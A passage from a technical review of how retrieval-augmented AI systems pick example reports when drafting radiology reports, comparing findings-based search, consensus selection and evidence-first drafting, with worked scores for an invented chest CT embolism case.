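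If CLarGen's search chose the exemplars for the exemplars-only test as usual, it used findings predicted from the patient's own scan. The choice of exemplars would then have conveyed case evidence, as it did in the brain MRI tests by Sun and colleagues, so the result would not show what a model can do with examples of style alone.

Even a single retrieved report can score well without any rewriting. *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses another patient's report as its first draft. The unedited draft had an average F1 of 0.439, which rose to 0.538 after a small trained model gathered evidence for the case.

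Giving the language model only the detected findings produced an F1 of 0.408, well below the 0.519 that the detector alone scored in a separate comparison. The model may have left out findings it was given. But its text overlap was also extremely low, and the program that extracts findings for scoring may have misread unfamiliar wording. In that case, some of the benefit of adding exemplars came from phrasing that the program could recognize. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other language models, and CLarGen's F1 stayed between 0.495 and 0.509. That check covered the full system and CT-CHAT, so it doesn't show whether wording lowered the score of drafts written without exemplars.

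### Other ways to search by predicted findings

*CT-Agent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns the predicted findings into text before searching. A separate tool for each of ten chest regions, such as the lungs, heart and bones, answers a fixed question about that region, and the system joins the ten answers and embeds them as one text. It then retrieves the three nearest matches from 20,000 earlier cases, whose reports it has divided into the same ten parts. Sentences can express a lesion's location or size, which a list of 18 labels can't. However, the search still selects cases by similarity and doesn't require a retrieved report to agree with any particular finding.

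Mao and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of style. ROUGE-L was 0.346 with no examples, 0.440 with the same fixed examples for every patient, and 0.490 with retrieved examples. Fixed examples can't contain information about the current patient, yet they accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. The comparison measured only text overlap, so it can't show whether the retrieved examples made the findings more accurate.

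*EviAgent* divides its archive by condition before it searches. A classifier first lists the conditions it detects in a chest X-ray. For each one, the system embeds the image together with the condition's name, searches only that condition's store, and keeps the four best matches. The retrieved reports may also describe other conditions, and the system does not penalize them for this.

To avoid extra findings, the chest X-ray system in *AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) prefers a report that has every detected finding and none that the detector ruled out. If the archive has no such report, the system drops the second condition and accepts one with additional findings. Another chest X-ray system, *STRIVE* (2026), gives rare findings more weight when matching reports.

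In two of these systems, the examples changed the findings very little once the model had the detector's output. Zhang and colleagues' system had an F1 of 0.543 with detected findings alone and 0.548 with a matched report added. Also adding sentences about similar-looking lesions nearly doubled BLEU-4, a measure of overlap in four-word sequences, from 0.040 to 0.078, but lowered F1 to 0.526. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text introduced a bias in style. *EviAgent* reports a similar pattern on MIMIC-CXR, using a score for agreement on fourteen chest X-ray labels. Removing the classifier lowered the score from 43.6 to 23.1 out of 100, while removing retrieval lowered it only to 43.4. On two smaller collections, removing retrieval lowered it by about 2 points.

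These methods can also be combined. *MARCH* searches by both image and predicted findings, then has several agents work towards a consensus on the report.

### How many examples to show

Developers have chosen different numbers of examples. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues chose five. F1 was 0.483 with four reports, 0.489 with five and between 0.490 and 0.495 with six or more. These differences are within the variation between runs. *MedScribe* (2026), which also reports on chest CT, found stable results across the range it tested on 256 scans and used three examples to save computing time. *MonteRET* (2026) tested from one to ten on chest CT and chose ten, because small sets gave the model too little context. As the number grew, precision rose and recall fell slightly.

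For liver MRI reports, *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) found that adding examples to the prompt brought steady gains up to about 20 examples and had little or slightly negative effect beyond that. It tested each prompt on 5,000 reports with two general-purpose models. The gains were largest in fluency and in matching the correct diagnosis. The paper recommends more examples mainly when the prompt has few instructions.

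The best number of examples probably varies across systems. Examples add less when the prompt already contains detailed instructions and a list of findings. The quality of the archive matters too, because each additional report is usually a worse match than the one before. If CLarGen selected three of the four reports in the CT case, it would take report D first and then two negative reports, because only negative reports would remain.

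How often a system retrieves can also matter. Liang and colleagues built a system that retrieves sentences while it writes. Without retrieval, its F1 was 0.462. Adding retrieved sentences at fixed intervals raised F1 to 0.494 at a moderate rate but lowered it to 0.453 at the highest rate. More examples also give the model more facts about other patients to copy. F1 misses most of those errors, so a developer who chooses the number of examples by F1 alone could easily set it too high.

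### When the detector is wrong

Selection by findings depends on a detector that makes many mistakes. CLarGen's detector predicted an average of 6.06 findings per scan, compared with 3.43 in the reference labels. The detector's recall was 0.759, but its precision was 0.414.

Most of these errors reached the final report. CLarGen kept 87.9% of the detector's correct findings and repeated 84.4% of its false ones. A model that used the same image encoder but wrote directly from the scan repeated only 14.8% of the false findings. It also dropped 69.3% of the correct ones, so it was hardly safer. CLarGen's precision was 0.405, which Maye-Lasserre and colleagues overstate by calling it high. CT-CHAT's precision was 0.493, although it found far fewer of the abnormalities.

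CLarGen's prompt presents the detector's output as a definitive list of "Expert Findings" and instructs the language model not to contradict it. The exemplars can't provide an independent check on that output, because it helped select them. If the detector wrongly reports an effusion, the search will favour reports that describe one, and the model may copy a size and a side from them for fluid that doesn't exist.

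A missed finding is just as hard to recover. Suppose the detector had given the embolism in the CT case a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. Report D's agreement score would fall to −0.096 and its combined score to 0.352, below report A's 0.45. The prompt would then list embolism as absent and put a negative report first among the examples. The language model can't see the scan, so nothing in its input would suggest a clot.

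Some systems keep a log that helps people trace such errors. In one of *EviAgent*'s examples, the radiologist described mild congestion of the lung's blood vessels and cloudy areas at the base of both lungs. The classifier reported edema (a build-up of fluid in the lungs), and another tool marked the cloudy area only on the left. The system retrieved reports about edema, and its draft described edema and a cloudy area in the left lung. The paper argues that the log proves these errors came from the image tools, not the language model.

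That explanation doesn't cover everything in the draft. The draft mentioned an endotracheal tube, which usually enters through the mouth, but the radiologist described a tracheostomy tube, which enters through an opening in the neck. The classifier had reported only "support devices", and the system had retrieved reports about such devices. The mention of an endotracheal tube may have come from one of those reports or from the language model's reading of the X-ray, and the published log doesn't show which.

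## Choosing examples by consensus

Image similarity can miss a small clot, and so can a detector. Some developers therefore choose text by consensus, on the theory that a choice with more support is safer. But "consensus-based retrieval" can refer to at least four procedures, and a good result for one is little reason to trust another. A system can pick the retrieved text that most resembles the other retrieved texts, or merge the rankings of several search methods. It can also write a short answer from each of several sets of documents and keep the set whose answer best matches the others, or search a collection that experts have already agreed on.

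### The most typical neighbor

Image captioning offers a clear precedent for picking the most typical text. Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Language Models for Image Captioning*, tested a system that reused existing captions instead of writing new ones. For each new photograph, it found the 90 most similar photographs in a training collection and gathered the five captions attached to each, giving 450 candidates. It then measured how many short word sequences each caption shared with the others and chose the one with the highest average overlap.

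Odd captions can distort that average, so the system compared each caption only with the 125 that resembled it most. If sim(c, c′) is the overlap between two captions, the score is

score(c) = (1 / 125) · Σ sim(c, c′),

where the sum runs over those 125 captions. Devlin and colleagues reasoned that a caption that fits many similar photographs is less likely to mention something incorrect.

The borrowed captions had a BLEU score of 26.0, compared with 11.2 for a caption taken from the single nearest photograph. Two systems that wrote new captions both scored 25.7. Human judges then compared captions for 1,000 photographs with ones that people had written. They rated 27.6% of the borrowed captions as at least as good as the human one. The two systems that wrote their own captions did better, at 34.0% and 29.0%.

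A companion paper, *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (2015), suggests that borrowed captions may lose because they are too generic. "A red car" describes a red car better than "a car" does, but it is much worse if the car is blue. When the neighboring photographs vary, the caption that agrees with most of them tends to leave out the color.

Consensus also did worst on unfamiliar images. On the 20% of photographs least similar to the training collection, the borrowed captions scored 18.4 and the better-liked generator 20.9. On the most similar 20%, the borrowed captions led 33.2 to 29.9.

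A generic radiology report is riskier than a generic caption. "A car" is still true if the car is blue, but a typical chest report is a list of definite negatives, and "no pulmonary embolism" is false of a patient who has one. In the invented CT case, suppose reports A and B have a similarity of 0.90, A and C 0.80, and B and C 0.85. Report D, the only one on a patient with a clot, has a similarity of 0.30 to each of the others. The average similarities are

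Report A: (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.667  
Report B: (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.683  
Report C: (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.650  
Report D: (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.300.

The system would choose report B, a negative report, for a patient with a clot. This calculation doesn't use the new patient's scan.

Ignoring outliers, as Devlin and colleagues did, would widen the gap. If the system compared each report with only its two closest matches, B's score would rise to 0.875 and D's would stay at 0.30. An embolism report can be chosen only if the search returns enough other embolism reports to raise its score. With 450 candidates and 125 comparisons, more than a quarter of the retrieved reports would have to be about embolism.

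### Merging several searches

Different search methods can fail on different queries, so merging their results may recover documents that one method misses. A common way to do this is weighted score fusion. Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024), in *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, used it to find passages in 40 regulatory documents from Abu Dhabi's financial center. They combined BM25, a method that matches keywords, with two embedding models, one specialized in law and the other in finance. After scaling the three sets of scores to make them comparable, they computed

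score(p) = a · s₁(p) + b · s₂(p) + (1 − a − b) · s₃(p)

for each passage p. Their best setting gave a weight of 0.25 to keywords, 0.20 to the law model and 0.55 to the finance model.

On average, the top ten results from the finance model alone contained 78.95% of the relevant passages (Recall@10), and those from the combination contained 81.1%. Chasandras and colleagues chose its weights by trying a few on the same test questions, so the true gain may be smaller.

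Adding the law model to the finance model raised recall only to 79.4%. Adding keyword search instead raised it to 80.4%, even though keyword search was the weakest method on its own, at 69.9%. This is probably because the two embedding models tended to miss the same passages, while keyword search missed different ones.

Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher introduced in 2009, ignores the scores and uses only each item's position in each ranking. It is usually written as

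score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d),

with one term for each search method. Suppose an image search ranks the four CT reports A, B, C, D, and a search by detected findings ranks them D, A, B, C. The scores are

Report A: 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.03252  
Report D: 1/64 + 1/61 = 0.03202  
Report B: 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.03200  
Report C: 1/63 + 1/64 = 0.03150

Rank fusion puts report A first. When CLarGen averaged the scores from the same two kinds of search, report D ranked first, 0.747 to 0.45. D was far ahead on findings and only slightly behind on image similarity, but rank fusion ignores the size of those gaps.

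Adding a second image search that returns the same order as the first raises report B's score to 0.04813 but D's only to 0.04764, so D drops to third place. A prompt with room for only two examples will then omit the embolism report, although the extra search contributed no new information.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ConRAG*, tested several ways of merging searches on questions that require facts from more than one document. Their system searches for whole passages, for entities such as people and places, and for relations between entities. It then traces each entity or relation back to the passages that mention it. If T is a passage's text score and A is the average of its entity and relation scores, all between 0 and 1, the final score is

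S = T + A / (1 + A).

The second term is at most 0.5, so the rule gives the text search more influence than the other two combined, even though the paper's subtitle uses the word "consensus."

With GPT-4o-mini, this rule averaged 60.1% across two measures of accuracy and three sets of questions, compared with 57.7% for the text search alone. All four standard methods that Zhu and colleagues tried for merging the three searches scored lower than the text search alone, which shows that merging a good search with weaker ones can make the results worse. A plain average of the three searches scored 57.2%, and reciprocal rank fusion scored 55.7%.

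Zhu and colleagues also reduce the weight of entities that appear in many passages, which could be useful for choosing exemplars. An entity found in f of n passages has the weight

log(1 + (n − f + 0.5) / (f + 0.5)) / log(1 + (n − 0.5) / 1.5).

If a system applied this formula to the findings in the four CT reports, "no embolism", which appears in three, would have a weight of 0.30, and "embolism", which appears in one, would have a weight of 1. Agreement on a common finding would then count for less, but the search would still need evidence from the scan.

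### Comparing answers drafted from different documents

A system can also judge documents by the answers they lead to. Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Retrieval Augmented Generation*, arrange the retrieved documents into several sets. For each set, a model writes only the opening of an answer, which saves computing time. If oᵢ is the opening written from set i, its agreement score is

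Aᵢ = Σ sim(oᵢ, oⱼ),

summed over all the openings. The system takes the set with the highest score and writes the full answer from it.

On factual questions, the method did much better than ordinary retrieval. With Llama 3 8B, a small general-purpose model, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 51.5% on PopQA and from 43.4% to 59.0% on TriviaQA. The PopQA questions concerned relatively obscure subjects, so consensus can work on unusual cases if enough of the document sets support the right answer.

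Yin and colleagues' other two tests are more like report writing, because the retrieved texts describe other dishes or other photographs. Both tests measured only the wording, and the gains were small. BLEU rose from 29.23 to 30.10 for recipes, and BLEU-4 from 36.58 to 37.09 for captions.

The method would need changes before it could choose exemplars for reports. In the tests on factual questions, every set included the top-ranked document, so one misleading document could affect every answer. The openings were also very short, and nine tokens worked best for captions. For radiology reports, a system would probably have to compare draft impressions instead.

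Suppose each set in the CT case contains one report. A model that has no access to the scan will probably write three negative impressions and one positive, so the system will choose a negative exemplar. If the model has access to the scan and detects the clot, all four impressions may mention it. Comparing drafts therefore allows the case evidence to affect the result, while comparing the exemplars with each other does not.

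*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes WinnowRAG, a system that gives minority views more consideration. It sorts the retrieved documents into ten clusters by content, and a model answers the question separately from each cluster. A second model, the critic, identifies which answers agree, and the system merges their clusters. Over several rounds, the critic then rejects answers as wrong. The system discards most of the documents used for a rejected answer but keeps those whose content is close to a remaining cluster.

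This could help with the CT reports. If A, B and C formed one cluster and D another, each cluster would produce one answer, so the three negative reports would not outvote the positive one. The critic would then need the scan to choose reliably between the two answers.

WinnowRAG with Llama 3 8B was tested on two sets of factual questions. It scored 68.1% on PopQA, compared with 64.2% for the best alternative that needed no extra training, and led 66.8% to 62.1% on Natural Questions. Sorting the documents at random instead of by content lowered scores moderately, and removing the rounds of criticism lowered them most. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering may discard "subtle but relevant information in edge cases". In a radiology archive, that could easily include the only report on a rare condition.

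### Documents that experts have already agreed on

In the fourth procedure, people reach agreement before any search. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science*, built a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions about Long COVID. Its core collection is eight expert-selected documents, divided into 395 passages. An ordinary embedding search always gives the model the 25 passages closest to the question. Users can also add recent papers, registered trials and regularly updated reviews of trials. The prompt uses the expert documents to frame the answer, so that one early result doesn't outweigh established guidance.

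The consensus lies in the choice of documents, so there is no agreement score to compute. This consensus is looser than the name suggests, because several of the eight documents are review articles rather than formal statements by a panel.

Wu and colleagues compared the chatbot with OpenEvidence, another tool for clinicians, on 50 questions. GPT-4o graded the answers, giving the chatbot an average of 4.31 out of 5 and OpenEvidence 4.27. They treat this as a sign of feasibility rather than superiority. They did not test the chatbot without its expert documents, so the comparison can't show whether those documents helped. A review by six Long COVID experts was still under way.

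These documents provide reference knowledge rather than example reports, but a hospital could apply the same idea to its collection of examples. A panel of radiologists could agree on one good report for each common diagnosis and for several rare ones. The collection would then include a good embolism report even if embolisms seldom occur. The panel's approval would show that the report is well written, but the system would still need the scan to determine when to use it.

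### Choosing among finished drafts

A similar name belongs to a method that doesn't select exemplars at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CCS*, describe Clinical Consensus Selection, which picks one of several drafts of the same chest X-ray report. A model that can see the X-ray writes eight drafts, with some randomness so that they differ. The system compares every pair and gives draft i the score

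sᵢ = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ U(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over j ≠ i,

where N is the number of drafts and U(yᵢ, yⱼ) measures how well two of them agree. It returns the draft with the highest score. This is the same calculation as the one for the four CT reports, but here all the texts describe one patient.

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to measure agreement. Their main method compares embeddings of the drafts from a model they trained on pairs of X-rays and reports. They call it "image-grounded", although it does not use the X-ray when choosing a draft. Another method counts two drafts as agreeing when CheXbert, the program that labels fourteen chest conditions, finds the same conditions in both.

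| How the system chose the draft | Finding-level F1, fourteen conditions |
|---|---|
| One sampled draft, no selection | 0.452 |
| A random draft from the eight | 0.446 |
| Agreement on the fourteen condition labels | 0.446 |
| Agreement between embeddings | 0.471 |

Choosing drafts by agreement between their embeddings gave a modest improvement, and F1 also rose for three other report-writing models on each of three X-ray collections. Choosing by agreement on the condition labels did no better than picking at random, even though the test measured those same labels. Drafts agree most easily when they report little, so the vote tends to favor drafts that omit abnormalities, which Zhang and colleagues call "silence bias".

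The paper also reports separate scores for five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. F1 rose for all five, but these conditions are common, and the paper has no separate result for rare ones. No radiologist reviewed the drafts.

Such a review might find omissions like this one from their examples. The radiologist described a rounded cloudy area at the base of the right lung and could not rule out an abscess. The draft that won the vote didn't mention the area, yet it received a perfect F1 of 1.0.

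### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is good evidence when the parties tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three readers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and all wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%. A unanimous answer is then correct with probability

0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 98.5%.

If the three readers always make the same mistakes, they will always be unanimous and still be right only 80% of the time.

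Retrieved reports can agree just because one kind of report is common. If 95% of the reports in an archive are negative for embolism, a search that ignored the new patient's scan and picked three reports at random would return three negative ones 86% of the time. Agreement among reports A, B and C is therefore weak evidence about the new patient.

Models can also agree because they were given the same documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) measured how often different models assigned the same label, with and without retrieved text. Retrieval raised GPT-4.1 nano's agreement with every other model by about 15–25%. The models also became more accurate, so the shared text mostly helped in this test, but misleading text could increase agreement in the same way.

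Voting adds little when every voter has the same text. *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (Xie and Sun, 2026) describes a system in which three copies of a model each wrote a search query, then voted on an answer after each had received all the documents found. On three sets of single-step questions, exact-match accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary retrieval. On two sets of multi-step questions, it rose from 14.8% to 28.6% and from 25.8% to 29.8%. Multi-step questions need facts from several places, so much of that gain may have come from the extra queries rather than the vote.

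A single model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each multiple-choice medical question from one 8-billion-parameter model. On MedQA, a set of questions based on medical exams, all eight answers agreed at the first attempt on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. All eight answers came from a model with the same training data and misconceptions, so they were less independent than a panel's answers would be.

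When the eight answers differed, the system retrieved more evidence and tried again until they agreed. Questions that took more rounds to settle had higher error rates, reaching 58.2% for those settled in the fourth round. Hard questions probably take longer to settle, but the prompt may also have contributed. It included the model's earlier answers and an instruction to respond "towards lower entropy", which in effect meant making the answers agree.

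The remedy in *Unanimously Wrong* starts by comparing the reasons given for a unanimous answer. A separate model estimates whether the explanations in each pair support each other, since eight different justifications for one answer suggest that the answer has no consistent basis. Used alone, this check was only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.587 on MedQA.

The system then searches for evidence against the answer and asks the model to respond again. Across three sets of questions, this overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. Telling the model to challenge its answer without new documents overturned none of the 746 answers on MedQA. The retrieved counter-evidence had an effect, but roughly three-quarters or more of the wrong answers did not change.

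Finally, the system combines the two checks into one score and declines to answer when the score is too low. With the error limit set at 15%, it answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. If it had answered all of them, 13.4% would have been wrong, so the system withheld almost half its answers to reduce the error rate by about a third. The researchers tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, whereas a report contains many statements that could each be wrong.

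The search for counter-evidence suggests a way to test whether a conclusion came from the exemplars. If the draft for the CT patient excludes an embolism, the system could replace reports A, B and C with report D and draft again. If the conclusion changes, it probably came from the exemplars rather than the scan. An unchanged conclusion could still be wrong, for example because the model missed the clot both times.

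### How to test consensus selection

A fair test of choosing examples by consensus would keep the model, the patients and the number of examples the same and change only how the system chooses the examples. It should compare consensus with the best single search method, because merging searches can do worse than using one, and with random selection. If random examples work as well as those chosen by consensus, the benefit probably comes from showing the model what a report looks like rather than from the consensus. The main score should be accuracy on individual findings, with separate results for rare findings, which selection by consensus is most likely to suppress.

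| Study | Compared with one search or one draft | Compared with a random choice | Finding-level accuracy | Rare cases reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly: least familiar photographs |
| Chasandras and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly: questions on obscure subjects |
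| Wang and colleagues (WinnowRAG) | Yes | Partly: random grouping of documents | No | No |
| Xie and Sun | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these studies meets all four conditions. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but their method chooses among drafts. The others measured retrieval, question answering or wording, so they provide no direct evidence that choosing by consensus gives better examples for a medical or legal report.

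Separate results for rare findings matter because an overall average can hide complete failure on them. If 20 of 1,000 test scans show an embolism, a method that always selects a report of no embolism will be correct about embolism for 98% of all the scans, but for none of the 20 that show one.

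## Drafting from the case file and keeping examples to matters of form

In the invented CT case, three of the four archived reports exclude an embolism. If a system puts these reports in the prompt before it has worked out what the scan shows, they bias it toward the archive's most common conclusion. It is safer to establish the patient's findings first and use the archived reports only for the writing.

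### The order of work

The procedure has five steps:

1. Gather the case evidence, such as the scan, blood results and earlier reports, and keep the date of each item.
2. Turn the evidence into a list of findings, with a status, details and a source for each.
3. Retrieve exemplars that suit the list.
4. Write the draft, taking the facts from the list and only the form from the exemplars.
5. Compare the draft with the list, and remove anything that an exemplar introduced and the list doesn't support.

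For the CT patient, the list might look like this:

| Finding | Status | Detail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling defect | Present | One small artery, right lung | Today's CT |
| Pleural effusion | Absent | Both sides | Today's CT |
| Lung nodule | Absent | Both lungs | Today's CT |
| Strain on the right heart | Not recorded | – | None |
| Earlier embolism | Absent | In March | March CT report |

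"Not recorded" needs to be separate from "absent". Report D, on the other patient with a clot, might state that the right heart is not under strain. If the new patient's list had only "present" and "absent", the model could easily copy that sentence into the draft as a negative finding that nobody had checked. If strain is marked "not recorded", the draft should leave a visible gap for the radiologist to fill.

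When an exemplar conflicts with the case evidence, the system should always follow the case evidence. When two entries in the case file conflict, the system should keep both with their dates, because the older one may have been correct when it was written. A person should settle any conflict that the dates don't explain.

### What a search of the case file can miss

A long file may force the system to search for evidence instead of reading everything, and a search favors passages that resemble the query. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose doctors stopped Coumadin, a blood thinner, on December 13 because a tube site might bleed. A note from December 19 records that they had restarted it. A search for why they stopped the drug only needs to find the earlier note, but a report based on that note alone would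 wrongly describe the patient as off blood thinners.

Missing findings are harder still. A search can find the words "no effusion", but if nobody examined the heart, the file usually has no sentence recording that. The search will return its top passages anyway, and if they don't mention the heart, the model may treat that as a negative result.

Akinrele and colleagues tested five ways of giving a model a patient's history. They asked four open-weight models 1,000 questions about 100 histories, averaging about 30 hospital admissions each. Retrieving passages, with or without a set of extracted facts, generally produced the most accurate answers, ahead of supplying the full history. Supplying only the latest admissions lost the most accuracy when the answer lay further back in the history.

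In 286 of the questions, the record didn't support the premise, so the model should have declined to answer. Methods that did well on the other questions did not necessarily do well on these. Better retrieval may therefore help a model report the file's contents but not notice when information is missing.

A small model extracted at most ten facts from each admission, so searching the list would miss any others. A list of findings for a report should instead follow a checklist for that type of report and have no fixed maximum.

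In *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested small open models on the records of older intensive-care patients and found that retrieval helped only some of the models. For discharge summaries, retrieval raised Llama 3's average score for wording, meaning and medical concepts from 25.9 to 32.3, but lowered Mistral's from 31.7 to 31.0. For daily assessments and treatment plans written with the previous day's note, retrieval lowered Llama 3's score from 52.9 to 44.3, but raised Mistral's and Qwen's by two to three points.

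The discharge results are weak evidence about long files because the inputs were short, averaging about 500 tokens for the last 24 hours of a stay and 1,940 for 48 hours. The system retrieved at least ten passages, so it may often have returned most of the file.

An emergency physician also reviewed ten pairs of discharge summaries from Qwen and found somewhat fewer invented statements with retrieval. With or without it, the model struggled with diagnoses that doctors had considered early on and later ruled out. A search can make this worse if it returns the early note without the correction, but the model may not connect the two notes even when it has both.

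A case file often fits within a model's input limit, so its size alone is not a reason to use search. The histories in Akinrele and colleagues' test averaged about 35,000 tokens, and the longest had about 74,000. Two of the models that Kruse and colleagues tested could accept 128,000 tokens. If the file fits, it makes sense to include all of it when the report depends on changes over time or on something being absent. If it doesn't fit, the system can process every document in turn to build the list of findings, then search the file for details. Neither study tested this combination.

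### Finding the sentences behind an answer

ArchEHR-QA, a set of test cases built from hospital notes, measures whether a model can find the right evidence and cite it. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025) introduced it with 134 cases. Each has a patient's question and an excerpt from a clinical note, labeled to show which sentences are essential to the answer. The model answers in up to 75 words and cites the sentences it used.

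According to *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), the questions came from public health forums, and the dataset's creators matched them by hand to notes from hospital databases, so the notes are not about the people who asked. This is fine for testing citations, but a real patient's file would be longer and might not contain an answer.

In *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) separated finding the evidence from writing the answer. Their system first selected sentences from the note. A language model then wrote a template for the answer, and the system inserted the selected sentences word for word. On the test set, it cited 56.8% of the essential sentences, and 48.1% of its citations were to essential sentences. It scored 42.0 out of 100 overall, against 30.7 for the organizers' baseline.

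Exact copying kept the inserted sentences true to the note, but the answer as a whole could still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and lists three sentences from the note. One describes the wound healing afterwards, which can't be a reason for the operation. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the templates can introduce errors. They also often had to rewrite the copied sentences to fit the word limit.

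When building a list of findings, selecting too many sentences is probably better than selecting too few, because a later step can discard the extras. A small classifier that Kovács and colleagues trained found 91% of the relevant sentences in the development cases, compared with 73% for the language model in their main system. The classifier's precision was lower, at 46% against 56%.

In *LAMAR at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Yoadsanit, Lekuthai and colleagues tested whether example answers help when the prompt already contains the relevant note. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote example answers for the 20 development cases, and the prompt for each case included the examples from the other 19. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the examples with five retrieved articles from medical reference works. The table gives the F1 for citing essential sentences, out of 100.

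| Added to the prompt | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 | 49.2 | 57.1 |
| Example answers from other cases | 61.1 | 59.6 | 58.4 |
| Example answers with reasoning | 55.6 | 58.1 | 55.5 |
| Reference articles | 53.3 | 50.0 | 55.3 |

The models already had the facts. They seem to have learned from the examples which kinds of sentence to cite, which is a legitimate use of examples. Adding the reasoning behind each example answer lowered the score for all three models, which is weak evidence for leaving other cases' arguments out of the prompt. With only 20 cases, some of these differences could be noise. The score also covers only citations, so it would not show whether a model copied facts from the 19 other cases.

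The 2026 edition of the task has 167 cases. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), it scores finding the evidence, writing the answer and matching the two as separate subtasks. Report-writing systems would benefit from being scored the same way, because a single score can't show whether a system missed a finding or found it and left it out.

### When the prompt contains every fact

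Models may invent very little when someone has already gathered the evidence for them. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write letters asking US insurers to approve a treatment. The models wrote 135 letters for 45 fictional cases. Each prompt gave the patient's diagnosis, requested treatment and full history of earlier treatments. The prompts contained no examples, so the models had no example details to copy into the letters.

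Awan and Raza found no invented clinical facts, but they compared only five letters in detail with the case data. So small a sample doesn't rule out a high error rate. If 45% of all the letters contained an invented fact, five letters chosen at random would all be free of them about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). An audit of the automatic scoring led to 62 corrections, all of which raised scores, but the audit did not systematically check for scores that were too high.

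The check also did not cover billing codes for procedures and drugs, which were not among the five types of invention that the researchers looked for. The prompt, as the paper describes it, did not include these codes, yet 45 of the 135 letters contained them. The codes are reference knowledge, so a model may well remember the right one. The other 90 letters had none, and only 12 of the 135 stated how long the approval should last.

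Real case files are incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and Awan and Raza warn that models may invent details more often when working from them. Their result supports gathering the facts before writing, but it can't show how well a model would avoid copying content from an example report.

### How STRIVE separates findings from style

*STRIVE* follows the drafting procedure more closely than the other systems here. It writes chest X-ray reports that compare the current image with the patient's previous one. Before writing, it builds a "structured clinical state" with an entry for each of fourteen labels, such as edema or support devices.

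Separate models supply different parts of each entry. One combines the output of seven existing X-ray models and marks each finding as present, uncertain or absent. Another adds the severity and location of diseases that are present. A third compares the two studies and labels each disease as new, increased, stable, decreased or resolved, or assigns no change. In one example, fluid around the lungs is listed as present, small, bilateral and stable.

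Fixed rules then remove contradictions. For example, a finding that is present can't also be "resolved", so the system changes that label to "decreased". The entries don't link to a region of the image, but a developer can trace an error to the model that produced it.

The system next retrieves three reports whose positive findings match the patient's. It gives each finding the weight

w = log((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1,

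where N is the number of reports in the archive and n is the number that contain the finding. The match between a patient and a report is then

similarity = (weights of shared findings) / √(weights of the patient's findings × weights of the report's findings),

with each set of weights added up first.

STRIVE's fourteen labels don't include embolism, but the same formula could work for CT. Suppose an archive of 999 reports has 9 that describe an embolism and 249 that describe an effusion. The weights are 5.61 and 2.39. For a patient with both conditions, the similarities are

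Report with only an embolism: 5.61 / √(8.00 × 5.61) = 0.84  
Report with only an effusion: 2.39 / √(8.00 × 2.39) = 0.55.

Without the weights, both reports would score 0.71. The formula also lowers the score of a report with extra findings. Because "no finding" is one of the labels, a normal scan should match normal reports, whereas CLarGen's formula can favor a report of disease for a healthy patient. But the match ignores severity and location, so the exemplar for a patient with a little fluid on the right could describe a lot of fluid on the left.

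A general-purpose language model then writes the report. Its prompt contains the structured state, the three exemplars and a first draft from another model that takes the X-ray as input. The prompt instructs the general-purpose model to take the findings from the state and use the first draft for details such as devices and measurements. It labels the exemplars "STYLE ONLY" and adds that "their findings are not yours". If the sources conflict, the state takes priority.

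Finally, the system compares the draft with the state and makes small edits. It adds any positive finding that the writer left out. It removes a positive finding that the state doesn't support only if the image models also give it a probability below 0.3. It then adds missing words such as "stable" or "increased".

### What STRIVE's results show

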